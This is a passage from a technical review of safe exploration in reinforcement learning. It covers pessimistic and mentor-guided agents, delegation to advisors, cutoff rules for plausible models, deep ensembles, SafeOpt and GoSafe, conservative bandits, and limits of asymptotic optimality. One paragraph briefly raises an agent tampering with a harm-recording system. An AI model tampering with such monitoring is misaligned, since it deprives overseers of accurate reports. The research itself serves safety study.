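One precedent may not be enough for the agent to cause $E$ itself. It can cause $E$ for the $n$th time only if $n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2 > L/2^{K(E)+C}$. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences, so the agent learns only slowly from them that $E$ is survivable.

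The two agents compare as follows.

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for acting | Best worst-case value over the plausible set | Best expected value, with a possible loss of $L$ |
| When a mentor acts | A sampled mentor looks better by a random margin, or every policy has a worst case of 0 | Expected value is −1 or lower, or a random episode is under way |
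| Performance | Matches one mentor in the limit, with no rate | Matches the best of several mentors on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ steps |
| Safety | Probability at least $1-(1-\beta)/(c_E w(\mu))$ | Certain if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |

The newer safety result does not depend on the true world's prior weight, so it removes one of the two small numbers in the earlier bound. The other difficulty remains, because complicated events still require extreme caution. Both performance results compare policies from the agent's current position, so the objection about traps applies to both.

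No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every program. Cohen and Hutter provide an algorithm that approximates their own agent, but it is practical only for very simple sets of models.

### Taking the mentor's avoidance as evidence

Neither agent treats the mentor's refusal to take an action as a sign that the action is dangerous. An agent that does can resolve its doubts even if nobody takes the action.

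*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with two worlds. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1, and action $b$ leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and no algorithm does well in both. Kosoy therefore adds an advisor that chooses the action whenever the agent delegates. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

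Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a world and an advisor who behaves sensibly in that world. The agent takes an action by itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, including the advisor's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff.

Suppose this agent faces the irreversible version of the running example. The advisor takes the risky action 10% of the time under the benign hypothesis and never under the harmful one. Each time the agent delegates and the advisor takes the default, the odds in favour of the benign hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9. They start at 9 to 1 and drop below 1 to 1 after 21 such choices. With a cutoff of 1%, the agent discards the benign hypothesis after 65 such choices. It then stops delegating and avoids the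 risky action, and its models no longer disagree.

If the risky action is safe, an advisor who takes it 10% of the time will almost certainly take it at least once in those 65 choices. But an overcautious advisor may never take it, which violates Kosoy's assumption and leaves the agent almost certain of a danger that does not exist. The 2020 agent would also avoid the action, but its odds would still be 9 to 1, so it would need much less evidence to change its mind.

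Kosoy proves that the average regret, measured against the best possible policy, tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is a stronger standard than matching the advisor. The number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so an agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead makes about ten times as many delegations in total. The proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

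### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In a large world the agent may never see the same state twice, so Plaut and colleagues assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. They call this *local generalization*. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen, and otherwise mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm.

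*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) dealt only with avoiding disaster. Its follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proves that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns a high reward. Over $T$ steps, both the number of questions and the total regret grow more slowly than $T$. The paper measures regret by starting the agent and its mentor in the same state and letting each follow its own path. An agent that falls into a trap therefore accumulates regret for the rest of the run, which meets the paper's objection to the earlier guarantees.

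The guarantee is weak when many features matter for judging similarity. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on total regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten.

This agent can also stop asking without learning what an avoided action does. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what the mentor would do in the current state. If the mentor always takes the default in states of a certain kind, the agent learns to do the same. Those states become familiar and the agent stops asking about them, but it has never seen what happens when the alternative is taken.

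### When the mentor knows more than the agent

Cohen and Hutter define every mentor-model as a policy that depends only on the history, which the agent also sees. But real mentors often know things the agent doesn't. For example, a mentor might cross a frozen lake only when a neighbour tells her that the ice is thick.

Suppose the ice is thin one day in five. The agent has two models, one in which crossing is always safe and one in which it is safe four days in five, and at first considers them equally likely. It then sees the mentor cross safely 50 times. Under the second model, this has probability $0.8^{50}$, so the odds against that model rise to about 70,000 to 1. Even an agent with $\beta = 0.9999$ drops that model from its plausible set. The agent may then start to cross by itself, although the second model was right about the risk of doing so.

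The theorem on precedent gives no protection here. If $E$ is "somebody crosses the lake", the mentor has already set the precedent. If $E$ is "somebody crosses on thin ice", the theorem does not apply, because it covers only events that depend on the history and the next action, and the agent's history does not show whether $E$ is about to happen. The designer could instead define $E$ by what the agent sees after falling through, but then $E$ would happen only after the fall, when asking the mentor is of little use.

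The proof also assumes that one of the agent's world models is true, and in this example none can be. The probability that a crossing is safe depends on who decided to cross, but a world model's predictions depend only on the history and the action. Telling the agent which actions the mentor chose would let it model the difference. But the mentor's crossings would then have to count as poor evidence about the agent's own, and the agent would learn less from its mentor.

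In other respects, these proofs require less of a mentor than many schemes for human oversight. The mentor only has to choose safely when its turn comes. It does not have to inspect the agent's plans or recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, which may be hard even for someone who would never carry it out. Choosing safely may still be difficult because, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, a mentor who takes over inherits whatever the agent and the other mentors have done so far, and may face a situation it would never have got into by itself.

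## Can caution fade when no evidence about the risky action arrives?

An agent's caution can end even if the odds between a model that predicts harm and one that doesn't stay fixed forever. A worst-case agent considers only the models in its plausible set, and the model that predicts harm can drop out of that set without any evidence against it.

### How the plausible set loses a model

Suppose an agent starts with 102 models. The true model has a weight of 0.49 and predicts that the risky action is good. A second model, with a weight of 0.01, makes the same predictions except that it predicts the risky action will be ruinous. The other 100 models have a weight of 0.005 each. They agree with the true model about the risky action but disagree with it about ordinary matters, such as tomorrow's weather.

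With $\beta = 0.95$, the true model and the twin enter the plausible set first. Their combined weight is only 0.5, so the agent must also include 91 rivals. Only the twin predicts ruin, but under the worst-case rule one such model is enough to keep the agent on its default.

The agent then watches the weather, which rules out the rivals. Ruling out all of them would raise the true model's weight to 0.98 and the twin's to 0.02. But the twin drops out once the true model covers 95% of the posterior by itself, which happens while three rivals are still left. The true model's weight is then 0.49/0.515, or about 0.951, and the agent takes the risky action.

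The odds between the true model and the twin stayed at 49 to 1, and the twin's weight doubled. The agent had considered the twin only because the rivals had half the posterior weight, so it had to include models far down the ranking to reach 95%. Its caution about the risky action therefore depended on its uncertainty about the weather.

If the twin had been right, the agent would have seen the same weather and taken the same action, with ruinous results. The agent itself assigned this a 2% probability.

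### Which cutoffs keep the twin?

Once the rivals are gone, the twin drops out of the set if $\beta$ is below 0.98. It stays if $\beta$ is exactly 0.98, because Cohen and Hutter require the set's combined weight to exceed $\beta$. In general, if the twin's prior weight is $c$ times the true model's, the twin stays after the rivals are gone only if $\beta$ is at least $1/(1+c)$.

A simpler rule keeps every model at least 1/100 as probable as the leading one. The twin is 1/49 as probable as the true model, so the rule keeps it. Evidence about the weather cannot change this ratio.

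Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a rule that lies between these two. They rank the models by weight and keep the $n$th one if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\sum_{m\le n} w_m$$

so a model needs at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the models above it. The twin's share is 0.01/0.50 at the start and 0.02/1.00 at the end, which is 0.02 both times. Refuting a rival below the twin leaves this share unchanged, and refuting one above it makes the share larger. Under this rule, then, the agent can't lose the twin merely because its rivals fail.

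Kosoy instead permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a fixed floor $\eta$, so a hypothesis can be lost before its weight has a chance to rise. With a floor of 0.015, the agent would discard the twin at the start, although its weight would have reached 0.02 once the rival hypotheses had been eliminated.

| Rule | Loosest cutoff that keeps the twin | Models in the set at the start with that cutoff |
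|---|---|---|
| Cover a fraction β of the posterior | β = 0.98 | 99 |
| Keep models within a fixed ratio of the leader | 1/49 | 2 |
| Keep models with a share α of the weight down to their rank | α = 0.02 | 2 |
| Discard models below a floor η for good | η = 0.01 | 2 |

An agent that uses the coverage rule must at first also consider 97 rivals to keep this one twin. If each rival predicted that a different action was ruinous, the agent would avoid 97 more actions until the evidence refuted those rivals.

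The cutoffs in the table assume that the evidence never misleads the agent. If random observations favour a false model for a while, the true model and the twin lose weight together. By Doob's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the twin's weight never falls below 0.0005, a twentieth of its starting value. A cutoff of 0.0005 ($\beta = 0.9995$ for the coverage rule) therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping the twin under any of the four rules.

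Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of models like this whose difference matters for safety. One model predicts whether harm has occurred, and the other predicts whether a recording system will report harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the system works, so the odds between them stay the same. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the probability that both stay in the set until the system first fails approaches 1. If the first model counts tampering with the system as harm, the agent then has a reason not to tamper even once.

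### What a lasting cutoff costs

A cutoff strict enough to keep a true warning also keeps a false one, because the twin has the same weight in either case. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, noting that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data.

One experiment measured the trade-off in a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features, and its average reward depends on which features count. The agent isn't told which ones do, and all 1,024 possible combinations are equally likely at the start. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but a reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode and ends it early. A guardrail blocks an arm if any theory in the plausible set gives it too high a probability of causing an explosion. The episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm.

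Over 10,000 episodes, with an $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few arms and explosions were frequent. With an $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. The mathematical guarantee that the truth stays in the set with 95% probability holds only if $\alpha$ is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In practice, when $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail overestimated the danger much more often than this guarantee requires, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger.

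A strict cutoff may also make an agent ask for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same $\alpha$ rule to an agent that imitates a demonstrator. The agent takes an action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $w$ the prior weight of the true model, then

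$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w+12)$$

Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller therefore makes the bound a thousand times larger.

In practice, the agent can ask for help far less often than the bound allows. In one simulation, it learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the demonstrator and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. The bound is then about $10^{50}$ requests, far more than the 32,768 steps in a run. But over 20 runs, the agent asked only 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the steps when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. It asked so rarely because each answer helped to settle what the models disagreed about. When the models disagree about an action that nobody takes, the agent gets no such answers.

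### Models the agent discards for good

Kosoy's agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a floor $\eta$ so that it can take calculated risks. Without the floor, it would have to delegate whenever any hypothesis, however improbable, implied that its chosen action might be unsafe. If it starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or about 5% for 100 hypotheses and a floor of 0.0005. Halving the floor halves this bound but doubles the bound on the expected number of delegations.

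An agent may also drop models to save memory or computing time. If it merges models whose past predictions match, it loses the twin immediately, since the two models differ only about something that has never happened.

Sampling can lose the twin more gradually. Suppose an agent represents its posterior with 98 copies of the true model and two of the twin. After each step, it draws 100 new copies from the old ones, favouring models that predicted the latest observation well. Both models predicted it equally well, so the number of twins changes only by chance. With a probability of 98%, it eventually reaches 0, usually within a few dozen rounds, and the twin can't come back. In the other 2% of cases, all 100 copies end up being the twin, and the agent becomes certain of a danger for which it has no evidence.

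Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. An approximation that misses 2% of the posterior may still predict familiar events very well, but that 2% could include the only models that predict harm from the risky action.

### When the alarmist is wrong about something else

The twin is never ruled out because it agrees with the true model about everything familiar, but many alarmist models will disagree with the true model there and lose credibility as evidence accumulates. Suppose the default gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and an alarmist model assigns the reward of 1 a probability of 0.55. The odds against that model grow by about 0.5% per step on average, so they rise from 49 to 1 to 100 to 1 in about 140 steps, and to a million to 1 in about 1,950. Even a cutoff that requires very long odds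 will eventually exclude it.

This evidence is about the default, not the risky action. It counts against the alarmist's prediction of ruin only because the same model makes both predictions. An alarmist that put the default's probability at 0.6 and still predicted ruin would not be refuted. Cohen and Hutter's agent has such a model for every event simple enough for its model class, so refuting the alarmists that mispredict the default doesn't end its caution. An agent with only a few models may not have one, and can then lose its caution because of an error unrelated to the danger.

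### When the default gets worse

An agent can also take the risky action while still believing it may be harmful. Suppose the harmful model predicts a reward of 0.3 for the risky action instead of 0. A worst-case agent stays with a default that has a reward of 0.6, but if the default's reward permanently falls below 0.3, the agent takes the risky action because its worst case is now better. This threshold is the same at any discount factor, and whether or not the agent can return to the default afterwards.

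If the harmful model predicts a reward of 0 forever, the default can become equally bad but never worse. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, so Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor.

### When a neural ensemble agrees

Most practical agents don't have an explicit list of models with weights. A common substitute is a *deep ensemble*, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines as several neural networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. A cautious agent can defer when the networks' predictions differ widely. But training only fits the networks to the data, so none of them has to predict harm from an action that isn't in the data. If all five networks in an ensemble predicted a reward of about 0.9 for the risky action, a worst-case agent would take it.

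Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain why the networks in an ensemble can make similar errors. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network fits a curve with straight pieces and extends the outermost piece in a straight line beyond its data. If the real curve bends there, every network in the ensemble may be wrong in much the same way. They tested this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. An exact model of the wave could use the training data to answer 56.3% of distant queries, but deep ensembles were confidently wrong on those queries.

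*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected traffic sensors. It separates uncertainty caused by noise from that caused by disagreement between ensemble members. The ratio of disagreement to noise was well below 1, compared with about 5 in an earlier study of computer vision. When the inputs moved away from the training data, errors grew, but an ensemble improved the likelihood score by less than 3%.

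In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied networks that predict the effects of actions. Near the training data, predictions tended to have larger errors when the members of an ensemble disagreed more. Farther from the data, disagreement became a worse guide to error. This matters for a cautious agent because its data doesn't include actions it has always avoided.

Disagreement is sometimes more informative. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that ensemble members often disagree more where training data are sparse, although it treats disagreement only as a proxy for uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied a robot's world model and found a correlation of 0.995 between disagreement and error, even after allowing for the robot's speed and the difficulty of each episode. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) concludes that researchers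 must check whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. An agent cannot make this check for an action it never takes, because it has no outcomes to compare with the predictions.

A designer could instead make the agent defer whenever an action is too far from its data, even if the ensemble agrees. This would make caution last, but distance predicts error only roughly. In the wave experiment, distance-based measures assigned the highest uncertainty to queries whose answers the data already determined. A score Vakalis tested, which combined disagreement with closeness to the training data, ranked errors on new groups of cases less accurately than disagreement alone.

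## What can reveal an action's effects without the agent taking the risk?

An agent can learn about an action it never takes if something connects that action to what the agent does see, such as a physical law, a simulator or the choices of a mentor. The connection is an assumption, and the agent's own data usually can't test it for the actions the agent avoids. Other methods let the agent take the action but limit what it can lose, which requires an assumption about how bad the loss could be.

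### When one parameter governs both actions

Suppose a machine normally runs at speed 1, and an agent is considering speed 3. The machine warms by $\theta$ degrees at speed 1 and by $3\theta$ at speed 3, and it breaks if it warms by more than 33 degrees. The benign model puts $\theta$ at 10 and the harmful model puts it at 12, so they predict 30 and 36 degrees at speed 3. They also disagree slightly about speed 1, where each temperature reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. If the benign model is right, each reading at speed 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by, on average, about

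$$e^{(12-10)^2/(2\cdot 4^2)} \approx 1.13$$

The odds against the harmful model start at 9 to 1 and reach about 1,000 to 1 after 38 readings. Even a worst-case agent with $\beta = 0.999$ then drops that model and runs the machine at speed 3, although nobody has ever tried that speed.

This works only because both models assume that heat rises in proportion to speed. A third model might assume that heat rises with the square of speed, so a machine that warms by 10 degrees at speed 1 would warm by 90 degrees at speed 3. Observations at speed 1 can't distinguish this model from the benign one. If the designer left the third model out, the agent will run the machine at speed 3 with more confidence than its data justify.

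*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also links actions through shared parameters, but uses several. Each action has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same unknown weights for every action. Data from the default help to estimate the weights, but only for features that the default has. If the default always has features (1, 0) and the risky action has (1, 1), data from the default reveal the first weight but not the second. If the default sometimes has features (1, 0.5) instead, comparing average rewards in the two cases reveals the second weight too.

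*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when shared structure is enough for a greedy agent to learn the best action. A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best under the model that best fits its data. The analysis assumes finitely many models, one of them true. A *decoy* is a false model that ranks an inferior action highest and correctly predicts that action's average reward. In the running example, the harmful model is a decoy if the benign model is true, because it ranks the default highest and correctly predicts the default's average reward. If there is no decoy, the agent's total regret grows only logarithmically with time. If there is one and the agent starts with a single noisy sample of each action, it has some chance of taking the decoy's action forever.

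A problem with two actions has no decoy if their average rewards add up to a known total. If the total is 1.4 and the default turns out to average 0.6, the other action must average 0.8. But if the designer was wrong and the total is really 0.9, the other action averages 0.3, and the agent will find this out only after switching. Slivkins and colleagues also show that when rewards are linear in an action's features and the agent always faces the same choice, almost every problem has a decoy.

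The absence of decoys helps a worst-case agent less than a greedy one. Suppose the default gives a reward of 0.6, and there are two plausible models. In one, A gives 1 and B gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The default isn't optimal in either model, so it can't be a decoy's action. A worst-case agent that looks only one step ahead still chooses the default, because A and B each have a worst case of 0, and a coin flip between them has an expected reward of only 0.5. If mistakes are recoverable and the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.6, the agent tries A, since it can switch to B if A fails and the whole plan is worth at least $\gamma$. Patience helps here, unlike in the running example, because in every plausible model some action is better than the default.

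### Extending the safe region step by step

If similar actions have similar effects, an agent can approach a risky action by degrees. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, keeps a set of actions that it considers safe and tests only those. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, set out the rule for enlarging the set. Let $l(a)$ be a lower bound on the measured safety of action $a$, and suppose safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. A new action $a'$ is safe if

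$$l(a) - L\,|a-a'| \ge 0$$

For example, suppose the actions are doses of a drug, safety must stay at or above 0, and it changes by at most 1 per unit of dose. If the agent can measure safety exactly, it could proceed as follows.

| Dose tested | Safety reading | Highest dose now certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The reading of 0 leaves no margin for another step, so the expansion stops. Suppose safety falls to −0.5 at dose 4, returns to 0 at dose 4.5 and rises to 1.5 at dose 6. The doses from 4.5 to 6 are safe, and the best one may be among them, but the agent never reaches them. It would also stop at 3.5 if every higher dose were safe, because it can't rule out a fall in safety.

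SafeOpt makes progress where a worst-case agent might not because it uses worst-case estimates only to judge safety. Among the actions it considers safe, it chooses those that might have the highest reward or might enlarge the safe set. An agent that also judged rewards by their worst case would refuse a safe test that might yield less reward than the default. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the search continues until the algorithm can find no new safe points or no further improvement.

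The method depends on $L$. If safety could actually change by 2 per unit, a reading of 2 at dose 1 would be consistent with −2 at dose 3, which the agent had certified as safe. The agent could not detect this from readings at dose 1, however precise. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) note that finding an upper bound on the rate of change is not trivial in practice. Most versions of SafeOpt instead rely on a statistical model's confidence bounds, whose width users usually fix at two or three standard deviations. Stenger and colleagues say that this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, though the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious. They also cite a 2019 study in which badly chosen model settings led to safety violations.

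GoSafe lets an agent try control settings outside the certified region and switch to a backup policy before a failure occurs. Baumann and colleagues point out that this is possible because a robot's failure often takes time to develop. GoSafe first learns from which states its backup policies can still recover, then intervenes if a trial brings the robot to the edge of that set. Under assumptions about the robot's dynamics, it finds the best safe settings with high probability, even if they lie in a region disconnected from the certified one. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. It would not help in the irreversible version of the running example, where a bad trial leaves no time to intervene.

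An agent that moves through a physical space also needs a way back. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) therefore restricts its agent to places it can safely reach and return from. Its goal-directed version explores only as much as the current task needs, so it may leave many safe places uncertified.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Recent work applies similar ideas to robots with many more adjustable parameters. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give an agent a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. The agent has a budget $d$ for the total discounted cost of an episode. Before it takes an exploratory action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it checks whether

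$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the fallback. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent takes the action if the second term is 3 and uses the fallback if it is 5.

The agent plans its exploration in a learned simulation that ends whenever the fallback would take over. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that earns more reward than the fallback without triggering it. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the agent's policy approaches the best safe one. They also report better safety and performance than competing methods on two standard benchmarks. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe under every model the agent starts with, and that there are known limits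 on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change and on how complicated the dynamics are.

In the running example, an agent using this method falls back every time if the harmful model predicts more harm than the budget allows. Only evidence from nearby actions could rule that model out, and the example has no nearby actions.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the full set of plausible models with a finite sample and require each action to be safe under every sampled model. This makes the worst-case calculation practical, and they report safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot. But a small sample can miss a rare harmful model, as can an ensemble of neural networks.

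Other guarantees from 2026 depend on how much data the agent collects before each change. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that changes its policy in small steps. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability any later violation is at most the bias of the agent's estimates plus a sampling error. More trial runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every policy its agent tries over $T$ rounds keeps a safety margin. To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,000 rounds, $\delta$ must be 0.00005.

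### Paying for trials out of past rewards

An agent can also accept a small, limited loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If $\mu_0$ is the default's average reward, $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the action chosen at step $s$ and $\alpha$ is the share the company can afford to lose, the agent must keep its budget

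$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

at or above 0 at every step. In the running example with $\alpha = 0.1$, each default step adds $0.1\times0.6 = 0.06$ to the budget. A trial that pays 0 costs 0.54, so nine default steps pay for a trial on the tenth. If the trial fails, the agent has earned 5.4, exactly 90% of the 6 it would have earned from the default.

In general, one trial requires $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ default steps, where $\alpha$ is the agent's tolerance for loss. A tolerance of 1% requires 99 steps, and an agent that tolerates no loss never tries the action. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that it is impossible to guarantee that a learning agent never earns less than the baseline would actually have earned.

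When rewards are noisy, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues treats each action's average reward as the lowest value consistent with the data, or as 0 if the action is untested. It alternates between saving and exploring. Wu and colleagues prove that this adds only a fixed amount to the usual bound on regret, whereas saving the whole budget first would multiply the regret. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a related algorithm for linear rewards often plays the baseline for a very long time before it starts to explore.

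All this assumes that a bad trial loses the agent only one step's reward. In the irreversible version, the agent's total stays at 5.4 after a bad trial on the tenth step, while the required total keeps growing by 0.54 per step, so the agent breaks the constraint on the next step. If the agent's life has a fixed end, it can first collect enough reward to meet the constraint even after an irreversible bad trial. In a life of 1,000 steps, the agent earns 540 from 900 default steps, which is 90% of the default's total for the whole life. It can then try the risky action on step 901 without breaking the constraint, whatever the outcome, but it has only 100 steps left to benefit.

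### Records of what others did

An agent may be able to learn an action's effects from records of others who already took the risk. Suppose a hospital gave a new drug to a random 5% of its patients. An agent can estimate what would happen if everyone received the drug by giving each treated patient a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$. The estimate is noisy, since 1,000 records contain only about 50 treated patients. If no one had received the drug, weighting the records could not reveal its effects.

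Records may lack an action because everyone else avoids it too. Slivkins and colleagues describe customers of an online platform who read earlier reviews and choose familiar or well-reviewed products. Each customer acts sensibly, but together they may leave a good product without reviews. Collecting more of these records might then add no information about that product.

The people in the records may also differ from those the agent serves. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) imagine a drug trial at one hospital that relies on data from another, whose patients are younger. Suppose 20% of the patients in the data are over 70, compared with 60% at the trial hospital, and the drug harms 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones. The drug then harms 10% of the patients in the data, but weighting the older patients' records by $0.6/0.2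 = 3$ and the younger patients' by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ gives 20%, the correct figure for the trial hospital. The weights can't correct for differences between the hospitals that nobody recorded.

Avery and colleagues use records of past patients who received standard care, the default treatment. They count a new treatment as safe for a patient if the outcome is not much worse than standard care would have given, but nobody can observe the standard-care outcome once the patient has received the new treatment. The method therefore uses the records to calculate an upper bound that the standard-care outcome has only a small probability of exceeding, and compares the new outcome with that bound. This avoids having to determine whether the two treatments would work for the same patients, but it can make the comparison too strict. If standard care succeeds half the time, the bound is a success, so every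 failure of the new treatment counts as worse than standard care, even when standard care would also have failed. The guarantee also allows a fixed share of violations, such as 1% of patients, which would be too many if a single violation were ruinous.

### Simulators and small trials

A simulator lets an agent see the results of a harmful action without causing harm. To apply those results to reality, the agent has to assume a limit on how much the simulator and reality differ. Wendl and colleagues include this limit in their set of plausible models. In the drug example, suppose the simulator predicts a safety of 2 at dose 6 and is wrong by at most 1.5. The real safety is then at least 0.5, so the agent can go straight to the safe region that SafeOpt could not reach.

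The agent can compare the simulator with reality only up to dose 3.5, but it needs to know the simulator's error at dose 6. A simulator that leaves out an effect found only at high doses could still match every real test so far. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that combine many cheap simulations with a few accurate but expensive experiments on real equipment. These experiments can correct the simulator's errors, but a cautious agent runs them only where it already considers them safe.

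A small trial limits the damage. Wu and colleagues mention that companies commonly show new web content to perhaps 10% of visitors, which would cost them at most 10% of their revenue even if none of those visitors clicked on anything. The result carries over to everyone else only if the content has the same effect at full scale. For instance, a shop that offers a discount to a tenth of its customers won't find out how its competitors would respond if it offered the discount to everyone.

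### Learning about one option while using another

In the running example, the agent can learn about an action only by taking it. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, drop this assumption. An investor can research a company without buying its shares, and a government can study a policy without adopting it. Their agent uses one project at a time but divides its attention between two. Conclusive news about a project arrives at random, at a faster rate when the agent gives the project more attention. They prove that if the agent can give any fixed share of its attention to a project it isn't using, it uses the better project in the long run. If it can attend only to the project it is using, it may settle on the worse one.

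Suppose full attention to the risky action would bring news once in 100 steps on average, and the agent can spare a tenth of its attention, so that news takes 1,000 steps on average. If only good news can arrive, the agent stays with the default until it does. If only bad news can arrive, silence counts in the action's favour, and after $t$ steps without news the odds on the benign model are

$$9\,e^{t/1000}$$

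A worst-case agent with $\beta = 0.95$ needs odds above 19 to 1, so it takes the risky action after about 750 steps without a warning. If the harmful model is true, there is a 47% chance that no warning arrives before then. With $\beta = 0.999$, the agent waits about 4,700 steps, and the chance of no warning falls to 0.9%.

An agent can learn an action's effects without taking the risk only if it has a reliable source of information that doesn't depend on anyone taking the action. Someone researching a company can read its accounts, but if nobody has ever taken an action, there may be nothing to investigate except theory. An agent that overestimates how quickly bad news would reach it will also treat the absence of bad news as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

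### Why no remedy works in every world

A designer could try to avoid these assumptions by requiring the agent to explore until it has found the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study a requirement of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. They prove that for such an agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that from some point on the agent has no recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing it.

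One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in that state has lost much of its normal ability to act. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring.

The proof starts with an agent that keeps getting the chance to try something but stops after $n$ attempts. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until attempt $n+1$ and then gives maximal rewards forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second environment it misses the best policy forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything. If each dangerous attempt has at least a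 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and that chance tends to 0 as the attempts continue.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids novel events because it considers a world that turns into hell after the event. Another possible world turns into heaven after the same event. Both match the true world until somebody causes the event, so evidence gathered before then can't show which one to plan for. No agent can therefore guard against every such hell and also find every such heaven.

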